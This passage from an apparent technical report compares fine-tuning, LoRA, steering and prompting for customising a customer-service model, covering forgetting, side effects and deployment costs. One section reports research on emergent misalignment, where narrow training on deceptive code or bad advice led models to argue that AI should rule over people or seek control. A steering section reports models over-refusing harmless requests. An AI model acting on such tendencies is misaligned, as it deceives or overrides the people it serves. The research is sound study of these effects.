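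Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate that gave each its best result on the new task, while Liu and colleagues compared all the learning rates they tried, along with copies of the model saved during training. On GPT-2, for every LoRA model there was a fully tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama-2-7B, provided it used the same type of optimizer as pretraining. But Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B only on mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning. The advantage Biderman and colleagues found for LoRA on code could still hold for larger models.

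Later results are also mixed. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six methods that train few weights. Models trained with LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings but the most in one of the other three, where the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that LoRA lowered scores on unrelated tests by 6.0 points, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning, and also taught the model the medical guidelines less well. The largest drop with LoRA was in following instructions. The paper suggests that the intruder dimensions described by Shuttleworth and colleagues may be responsible.

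Another remedy is replay, which mixes general text into the training data. In the Brazilian experiment, mixing equal amounts of medical and general text reduced the average loss from 1.9 to 1.4 points with the smaller training set, but lowered the score on one of the two medical tests by about 6 points. With the larger set, replay had almost no effect on forgetting.

A low learning rate can preserve more of a model's earlier abilities, and may take less compute than other remedies. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, and compared two supervised runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size. The run with the lower learning rate scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. A developer who compared only the tool-use scores would have chosen the run that lost more of those abilities.

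O'Neill and colleagues also used results on the target task to find that a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 was nearly optimal. The company could start with that rate, but it should also try a lower one and compare how each affects the model's other abilities.

### Learning from the model's own answers

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also affect forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, running each method dozens of times with different settings. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving scores on six general tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

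They found that they could predict forgetting from how much the model's answers to the new task had changed:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to message $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the tuned model's probability of doing so, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over messages. The result is zero if tuning hasn't changed the probabilities.

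Suppose the company's model opens 90% of its answers with "Your order" and 10% with "The order", and both are acceptable. Reinforcement learning with a reward that accepts either would not push the model to change these percentages. Supervised fine-tuning might reverse them if every example answer happens to start with "The order". The divergence for the choice of opening would then be $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76, although the answers would be no better.

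This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would change its outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a model given supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning retained as much as the model that produced them.

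The source of the examples therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm. If the company's own model drafts the answers and staff correct only the tone, the examples should be closer to what the model would already write. Answers drafted by a different company's model might use unfamiliar wording throughout, and training would teach that wording along with the tone.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) supports part of this account. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal computations behind earlier abilities, but the model took longer to learn the task.

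Joshi and colleagues dispute that learning from the model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, a supervised run on Llama-3.1-8B matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss on other tasks. Most of their comparisons are with self-distillation fine-tuning instead, in which the model writes an answer and learns from a copy of itself that can see the example answer.

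| New task for Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised: gain, loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6, 1.4 points | 37.0, 3.2 points |
| US bar examination | 23.3, 9.9 points | 26.7, 5.4 points |

These runs had the best combined score for learning and retention. The methods were about equal on science, but self-distillation did clearly better on the bar examination. A good learning rate can therefore remove much, but not always all, of the forgetting that researchers had blamed on supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so it is unclear why their supervised runs forgot so much more.

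### When narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning can give a model new harmful tendencies as well as make it worse at old tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some argued, for example, that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

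In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone can't explain the result, and the model seems to have learned something broader from answers that deceive the user. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests, so it differs from a model that has simply stopped refusing.

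Other training data have since produced the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, one each trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the subject of its training. Of these answers, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively, were misaligned. Even a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can cause the effect.

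How common emergent misalignment is depends on the model and the training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. For cases where the customer can't access copies of the model saved partway through training, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

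The size threshold is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which much smaller models became misaligned after training on bad advice. The type of data may explain the difference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that models trained on insecure code are more inclined to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. It also notes that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet say which is right.

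Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training makes a model's answers to some questions more misaligned than others. The activations that a question produced in the model before this training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly improved the model's broader behaviour while keeping the training loss as low.

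The company's examples are honest answers about parcels, so this research gives it little reason to expect such a severe change. It would have more reason to worry if its records included answers that misled customers about their right to a refund. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

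### What stronger steering costs

Steering doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause forgetting in the usual sense. It can still make the model worse at other things while the vector is on. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* finds that steering can also produce emergent misalignment.

The strength of the steering largely determines how much damage it does. When Wu and colleagues varied the strength of each steering method in the AxBench comparison, stronger steering always made the answers less responsive to the user. At the earlier layers, the concept score eventually fell too, so more steering produced less of the wanted behaviour. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off, because its answers showed the most of the concept at any given level of responsiveness.

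Too much steering harms the answers because it shrinks the model's original activations. Most current language models rescale the activations to a standard size before each step of a layer. Suppose a token's activations form a vector of length 10, and the steering vector has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction. At a strength of 5, the combined length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}$, or 11.2, and rescaling it to 10 shrinks the original activations to 89% of their former size. At a strength of 20 they shrink to 45%, and at 50 to 20%. As the strength increases, the activations for different messages become more alike, so the later layers have less information about what the customer asked.

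*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy Llama-2-70B-Chat lost on common sense, mathematics and programming when steered to refuse harmful requests that attackers had disguised.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
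| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

The first two increases in steering strength lowered accuracy only slightly. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the refusal rate by only half a point but lowered accuracy by 10 points, and at 2.0 the model did worse on both measures than it did without steering.

Steering can also change closely related behaviour. On the 7-billion-parameter version, a strength of 1.5 raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 49.9% to 80.1%, but also raised it for harmless requests that sounded dangerous, from 60.1% to 76.0%. Similarly, a formality vector might make the company's model sound cold when a customer reports a bereavement, even though its answers would still pass a test of formality.

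### Vectors that work on some inputs and not others

A good average can hide large differences between messages. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference vectors on dozens of behaviours and measured the effect on each question separately. It varied widely, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on almost half of the questions. If the same happened with a formality vector, some customers would receive more casual answers than before.

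Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to make a steering vector. All seven worked on average, but none was clearly the best, and all had the opposite effect on some inputs. Steering worked better when the activation differences between paired texts pointed in similar directions. The company could check this using the activations recorded from its 200 pairs before it steers any answers.

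Results can also fail to carry over from one model to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva et al., 2025) tested three methods that act on a model's internal computations, using up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The methods did not include the difference vectors that the company would use, but the results are a reason not to rely on success with one or two models.

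Sun and colleagues found similar differences in side effects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, went from refusing 73.9% of harmful requests to refusing 85.4%, while its accuracy on other tasks fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. DREAM-7B, which revises a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time, went from refusing 51.5% to refusing 72.0%, but its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 4.6%. The software steered DREAM-7B at every revision, so the effects built up. Even if the company used only more ordinary models, it would have to repeat its tests whenever it switched from one to another.

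### Fine-tuning and steering on the same examples

Sun and colleagues also directly compared the side effects of steering and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on the same texts they had used as examples of the wanted behaviour when making their steering vectors. The behaviours were refusing harmful requests, preferring truthful answers and reasoning more briefly.

Full fine-tuning had broadly the same trade-off as steering. It increased refusals, but the models also refused harmless requests and did worse on other tasks, especially Mistral-7B. It improved truthfulness modestly, but again weakened other abilities. For a similar loss of accuracy, fine-tuning shortened the models' reasoning about as much as steering did.

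This result applies to small training sets that show only one behaviour. So few examples contain little information, for either method, about what should stay the same. The company's 5,000 answers cover a wider range of situations, so training on them might cause less damage, but the experiment didn't test a set of that size.

Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect in these tests, perhaps because the learning rate was too low. LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters can change a model's behaviour enough to cause emergent misalignment, so this result doesn't show that they are too small to have an effect.

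Steer2Edit, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, uses a steering vector to choose small changes to the weights. It scores each attention head and each neuron (a small unit in the step that processes tokens separately) by how closely its average output points in the direction of the vector. This score, $g_i$, lies between −1 and 1 and determines the size of the edit:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho s,\, 0)}{\rho(1-s)}$$

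The developer chooses $\rho$, which limits the total amount of editing, and $s$, which sets how few parts of the model to edit. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $s = 0.5$, a part with a score of 0.1 is unchanged, while one with a score of 0.3 gets an edit of size 0.5. If a part's score is negative, the edit weakens its contribution. Each edit has more effect on inputs for which that part contributed strongly, so the change varies between inputs, unlike the change from a plain steering vector.

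On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edited model refused 88.1% of harmful requests and 66.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. At about the same rate of mistaken refusals, steering refused only 60.5% of the harmful requests. The edit, which is more selective, gave a better trade-off than steering but still lowered accuracy on other tasks from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best edit raised refusals to 97.0% but cut accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%.

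### Steering during training

A developer can also use steering to limit the side effects of fine-tuning. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) made difference vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that encouraged these traits, sometimes as a side effect of training on something else. Models whose activations moved further along a trait's vector during fine-tuning showed that trait more strongly afterwards.

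One remedy was to subtract the vector for the unwanted trait while running the finished model. This weakened the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, consistent with the other results on steering strength. The other remedy was to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, which limited the change in the trait and preserved more of the model's general ability.

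Steering a model towards sycophancy during fine-tuning can prevent it from learning to be sycophantic. Suppose that fitting the training examples requires a shift of 3 along the sycophancy direction. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce that shift. If the steering vector already supplies it, changing the weights to produce it would barely reduce the loss, so the gradient changes them little in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the shift disappears.

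The company could use this method if its best example answers also flatter customers. It would need a vector for flattery separate from the one for formality, since otherwise the method would also prevent the model from learning the tone the company wants. The company would also have to know about the unwanted trait in advance, or find it by comparing the activations for the example answers with those for the model's usual answers.

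### Finding and undoing unwanted changes

A company can read the instructions in a prompt, but it can't read a set of weights or a steering vector that way, so it has to test the model. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training itself, including the loss and how far the weights had moved, and found none that identified the harmful runs. However, different abilities tended to decline together. Testing general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine of their categories.

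A quicker search starts with small batches and lowers the learning rate whenever the model loses more than 2 points elsewhere. It needed 4 training runs instead of 21 and found the best settings on two of three tasks. On the third, its combined score was 2.72 points lower. At 67 cents a run, this search would cost the company less than $3 in computing, not counting the tests.

The divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured could serve as an early warning of forgetting. Measuring it requires only customer messages and the original and tuned models. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* finds that it doesn't fully predict what a model will forget, so tests of older abilities are still needed. The difference between the two models' activations offers another clue, since narrow fine-tuning leaves recognisable traces there.

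Steering needs the same tests, run on a wide range of messages because its effect is so uneven. The company can answer each message with the vector on and off and compare the two answers. It can do the same with a LoRA adapter, or with a fully tuned model if it has kept the original. Fine-tuning is therefore not inherently harder to check than steering, although comparing two full models takes more memory.

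A vector or a separate adapter is simple to remove. Subtracting a merged adapter can leave small rounding errors, so it is safer to keep the original model file. In every case, undoing the change also removes the behaviour the company wanted. If an adapter has made the model both more formal and worse at Spanish, removing it reverses both effects. Lowering the strength of the adapter or vector might give a better balance, but it would also weaken the formality.

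To keep the benefits of fine-tuning with fewer of its losses, Tang and colleagues have the tuned model write a draft. The original model then receives the user's message and the draft, with an instruction to treat the draft as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final answer. This kept 92.0% of the improvement from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. In the nutrition test, the share of replies in the user's language rose from 1.9% to 73.7%. The method requires two answers for every message. It might also suit the company poorly, because the final answer could bring back the original model's friendly, long-winded style, which the company wants to change.

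Past answers are also harder to explain because steering is so easy to switch on and off. Ostermann and colleagues warn that adjusting a model while it runs complicates accountability. If the company uses different strengths for complaints and thank-you messages, it can reproduce a bad answer only if it recorded which vector and strength the software used.

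## Which method costs less over a deployment

A company pays for customised behaviour when it prepares the model, each time a customer uses it, and again when a new base model takes over. The total is

$$C = P + cN + kR$$

$P$ is the cost of preparation. Each call, or request to the model, costs an extra $c$ because of the method, and there are $N$ calls. The base model changes $k$ times, and redoing the work costs $R$ each time. For the customer-service company and its 8-billion-parameter model, the parts look like this:

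| Method | Preparation | Extra cost of each call | After a change of base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, 67 cents of computing | None, but the model needs its own GPU | Train and test again |
| LoRA | 5,000 examples, about 45 cents of computing | None if merged, a small delay if not | Train and test again |
| Prompting | Writing an instruction | Reading the instruction | Test, and perhaps reword |
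| Steering | 200 pairs of answers, a search for layer and strength | A small delay | Record activations, search and test again |

$R$ is usually much smaller than $P$, because the examples remain usable. Checking 5,000 existing answers takes 83 hours, which costs $2,000 if staff time is $24 an hour. Moving to a new base model would then take another cheap training run and ten hours of reading test answers, and the reading would cost $240. Moving a prompt to a new model requires the same ten hours of reading.

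### A 1,000-token instruction against a $2,000 project

Suppose that the company can get the right tone by sending a 1,000-token instruction with every message, or by spending $2,000 more on a tuning project than on the prompt. Tuning pays off once the tokens it saves are worth $2,000:

$$N = \frac{\$2{,}000}{1{,}000 \times \text{price per token}}$$

OpenAI charges $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol. At that price, the instruction adds a fifth of a cent to each call, and tuning pays off after 1 million calls. At 1,000 messages a day, that takes about two years and nine months. If the staff had to write all 5,000 answers at five minutes each, the project would cost $10,000 and take 5 million calls to pay off.

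The calculation assumes that both models cost the same per token and work equally well, and that the tuned model needs no instruction. It also assumes that the provider charges full price for the instruction each time it is sent, which is no longer usual.

### Prompt caching

In the attention steps, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to pass information from that token to later ones. These depend only on the token and the text before it, so if every call begins with the same instruction, the keys and values for that instruction are the same every time. The provider can therefore use prompt caching, which means computing them once, storing them, and starting each later call at the first new token.

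The stored part must match exactly from the first token, so the company should put its instruction first and the customer's message and order details last. A date or a customer's name at the top would prevent reuse of everything after it.

Reused tokens cost half the normal price when OpenAI introduced caching for GPT-4o, and now cost 5% of the normal price on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* attributes the steeper discounts to more efficient software and hardware for running the models. A 95% discount multiplies the number of calls needed for fine-tuning to break even by about twenty.

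| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price | Break-even, uncached | Break-even, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 250,000 calls | 4.9 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 1 million | 19.5 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 2 million | 39 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | 20 million | 195 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on Fireworks AI | $0.30 | $0.006 | 6.7 million | 326 million |

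The Terra and Luna prices come from another version of OpenAI's price list, and the DeepSeek prices from Fireworks AI. With GPT-6.2 Sol and 1,000 messages a day, the company would need more than 50 years to recover its $2,000.

The cached figures use 1,024 tokens because OpenAI doesn't cache anything shorter on its recent models. Adding 24 tokens to a 1,000-token instruction therefore makes it far cheaper to send. By OpenAI's formula, extending even a 60-token instruction to 1,024 tokens, perhaps with sample answers, reduces its cost over many calls on GPT-6.2 Sol.

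These figures are a best case, in which almost every call uses the stored copy of the instruction. Storing the instruction costs 1.25 times the normal input price and keeps it available for at least 30 minutes after its last use. If 10% of calls had to store it again, the average price would be 17% of the normal one, and the break-even point for GPT-6.2 Sol would fall from 19.5 million calls to 5.7 million. Calls can miss the stored copy after a quiet night, or when heavy traffic spills over to a machine without one.

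### When tuned models charge more

Whether a tuned model costs more per token than a standard one depends on the provider. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, a tuned model has the same price per token as its base model. OpenAI charged 50% more for a tuned GPT-4o than for the standard model, at $3.75 instead of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 instead of $10 per million output tokens.

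If the company's typical call has 850 tokens of message and order details and a 150-token answer, that surcharge adds about 0.18 cents per call. Leaving out a 1,000-token instruction saved 0.25 cents at the full price, so the company would have recovered the $2,000 cost of tuning after 2.9 million calls. At the cached price it saved only 0.125 cents, so the tuned model would have cost more on every call.

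OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can tune GPT-4.1 but not the newer models. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3.00 for input and $12.00 for output, or 0.44 cents for the company's typical call. For the same call, GPT-6.2 Sol costs 0.52 cents with an uncached instruction and 0.33 cents with a cached one. Caching therefore makes the newer model cheaper to run, unless it writes long reasoning before each answer, which adds output tokens.

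### How the comparison looked in 2022

Fine-tuning once had a much larger advantage. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, compared the two methods on nine sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 20 to 70 examples for each. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, by training vectors that rescale its activations. Training on one set took half an hour on an A100 GPU and cost about $2. For prompting, they put the examples in GPT-3's input.

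| Model | Accuracy | FLOPs for each question | With cached examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned T0, 11 billion parameters | 72.4% | 1.1 × 10¹² | not needed |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 57.2% | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 66.6% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹³ |

The tuned model was more accurate than the largest GPT-3 and used about a thousandth of the computation per answer. Training it took no more computation than generating 20 answers with GPT-3.

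The last column applies their formula to the new question alone, about 103 tokens, and leaves out the roughly 4,000 tokens of examples. Liu and colleagues estimated that caching the examples would reduce computation about 41-fold and judged this far from enough. But the largest GPT-3 would still be at a disadvantage only because it had 16 times as many weights as T0, and T0's design passes each token through only about half of the network. The smallest GPT-3, with cached examples, would have needed only about a fifth more computation than the tuned model.

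Caching the keys and values for 32 examples of 512 tokens each would have taken up more than 144 GB for the largest GPT-3. It also wouldn't have changed accuracy, where the tuned model led by almost 6 points. The cost result no longer holds for a provider that caches cheaply. Whether the accuracy result still holds depends only on how well newer models follow prompts.

### Paying for hours instead of tokens

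A provider's standard model serves many customers from the same GPUs, but a fully tuned copy serves only one, who must also pay for the hours when the GPUs are idle. Hosting therefore adds a fourth term to the total cost: the hourly rate times the number of hours the copy is hosted.

Fireworks AI charges $8.00 an hour for an H100, or $70,080 for a year of continuous use. The $2,000 tuning project is a minor expense compared with that rental. For 1,000 messages a day, GPT-6.2 Sol with a cached instruction would cost about $1,200 a year, and GPT-6 Luna about $62. The rented GPU would become cheaper than GPT-6.2 Sol at around 58,000 messages a day. By default, Fireworks AI shuts down a deployment after an hour without traffic, but that saves little when a message arrives every minute or two.

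Microsoft charges by the hour for each tuned OpenAI model that a customer keeps available, even if nobody uses it. A reply in *Hosting Costs?*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, confirms that customers can't pause the fee, which was $1.70 an hour, or almost $15,000 a year, for a tuned GPT-4o. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Microsoft calculated that an hourly fee became cheaper than a per-token surcharge once usage passed about 700,000 tokens an hour. Fireworks AI also charges by the token to serve adapters for some base models, so a company with little traffic can use LoRA without renting a GPU.

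A company that has to run the model itself, perhaps to keep customer data in its own systems, needs a GPU whichever method it chooses. The H100 takes about 0.04 seconds to read a 1,000-token instruction, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent at $8 an hour. Even without caching, tuning would pay off only after 22.5 million calls. If the GPU has spare capacity, the instruction costs nothing extra, because the rent stays the same.

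### One variant and a thousand

With a single variant of the model, hosting on the company's own GPU costs the same for all four methods, so the ranking depends on preparation costs. The ranking is different for a firm that answers messages for 1,000 shops, each with its own tone. The table gives a rough comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model. It includes a day's work for each prompt, 33 hours for writing steering pairs and 83 hours for checking fine-tuning examples, all at $24 an hour, but excludes testing. One H100 can handle the total traffic.

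| Method | Preparation, 1 variant | H100s, 1 variant | Preparation, 1,000 variants | H100s, 1,000 variants | Yearly hosting, 1,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | $192 | 1 | $192,000 | 1 | $70,080 |
| Steering | $800 | 1 | $800,000 | 1 | $70,080 |
| LoRA | $2,000 | 1 | $2 million | 10 | $700,800 |
| Full fine-tuning | $2,000 | 1 | $2 million | 1,000 | $70 million |

Full fine-tuning can cost about the same as LoRA, but it becomes prohibitively expensive as the number of tuned copies grows, because each copy is hosted on its own deployment. A firm with its own servers could fit several copies on each GPU, but the weights alone would still fill 200 H100s.

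LoRA needs ten GPUs because Fireworks AI's *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?* gives a limit of 100 adapters per deployment, though Fireworks AI reports that Cresta, which makes call-centre software, ran thousands on one cluster. Separate adapters slow the model down when many requests arrive together, and Fireworks AI can't combine them with base models compressed to 8 or 4 bits. But at this scale, preparing the examples costs more than a year of hosting, so the firm would save more by having a model write them.

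A thousand steering vectors take up only 8 MB, and software can add a different one to each request in a batch. The firm would have to write that software itself, since steering has little ready-made support.

Prompting loses part of its caching discount when traffic is spread thinly. A shop with 20 messages a day gets one every 72 minutes on average, so OpenAI's 30-minute storage would often expire between them. OpenAI also offers 12-hour storage, which costs 2.5 times the normal input price to write to. On GPT-6.2 Sol, two of these writes and 18 cached reads a day would cost about 30% of the uncached price, instead of 5%. The firm can lower this cost by starting every prompt with the rules that all the shops share and putting each shop's own text after them.

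### When the base model shuts down

Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down along with their base models on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on October 14, 2026, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. It may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

GPT-4.1 was released on April 14, 2025, so a tuned copy can have run for at most 21 months. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, a company would need about 1,560 calls a day to recover $2,000 in that time if the alternative were an uncached instruction, and about 30,500 if the instruction were cached.

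The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI doesn't let customers tune, so they can't pay $R$ and continue as before. They have to turn their examples into a prompt or take them to another provider. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a Google customer, Cristobal, reported that a tuned Gemini model was due to expire with its base model and asked whether each retirement would mean paying for the tuning again.

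A company that keeps a copy of an open model's weights faces no shutdown date. It can keep using Llama-3.1-8B until a newer model is good enough to justify the work of switching.

### Moving an adapter to a new model

An adapter is fitted to the model weights it was trained with. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied phone-based adapters trained on how 19 users tag films. After an update changed Qwen3-4B's weights but kept its layers and vocabulary, the old adapters still loaded. However, their accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points, and they mistagged 23% of the films that the old model had tagged correctly.

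A new model generation can make it impossible to copy the old adapter. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers where Qwen3-1.7B has 28, and three-quarters of its attention layers are of a different type, so much of the old adapter has no matching weights in the new model. *Cross-LoRA* and similar methods try to convert the adapter mathematically, without new training. Chen and colleagues tested one published conversion method between two of Microsoft's Phi models, and it did poorly.

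Retraining on the users' own tags worked best, and the new Qwen models then scored more than 2 points higher than the old ones. For phones that have deleted the tags, Chen and colleagues have the old model tag up to 128 stored film descriptions, then train a new adapter to give the same probabilities as the old model. This came within 1.7 points of retraining on the real tags. A company that had to delete its customers' data after the first training run could use the same approach, as long as the old model still worked.

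*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost at about four hours on an A100 per adapter, or 8,000 GPU-hours for a provider with 2,000 adapters. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $8 per adapter, or $16,000 in total. Ten hours of human testing per adapter would cost thirty times as much.

Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B further pretraining on new text and found that an old adapter did worse on the updated model but still better than no adapter, so it can serve as a starting point. Their method searches for the best mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model's weights, then trains from there. It reached the required quality up to 8.9 times as fast as the methods they compared it with.

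### Moving a prompt or a steering vector

A prompt written for one model can be used on another, but it may not improve results there. Lesort and colleagues took prompts optimized for chess puzzles and tested them on other models. Of 49 combinations, 31 improved the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), however, reports that on a test of logical inference, borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the model's usual prompt.

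Shortening a prompt to save money can make it harder to reuse with another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) examines prompts cut down to the minimum that one model needs. Most also worked on other models, but one prompt made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five others. With caching, the company would also save little by shortening its prompts.

Steering vectors can transfer between related models. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites earlier work in which they transferred within one model family. Models of different sizes have different numbers of activations, so a vector must be converted before it can be used in a model of another size. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a conversion that uses the matrices that turn final activations into token scores, because these matrices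 have a similar geometry in related models. Converted vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly affected the 8-billion-parameter model in the same way as its own vectors.

The company would rarely need such a conversion, because it can make a new vector in about three seconds once it has its 200 pairs of answers. Finding the right layer and strength takes far longer, but a converted vector would need that search too.
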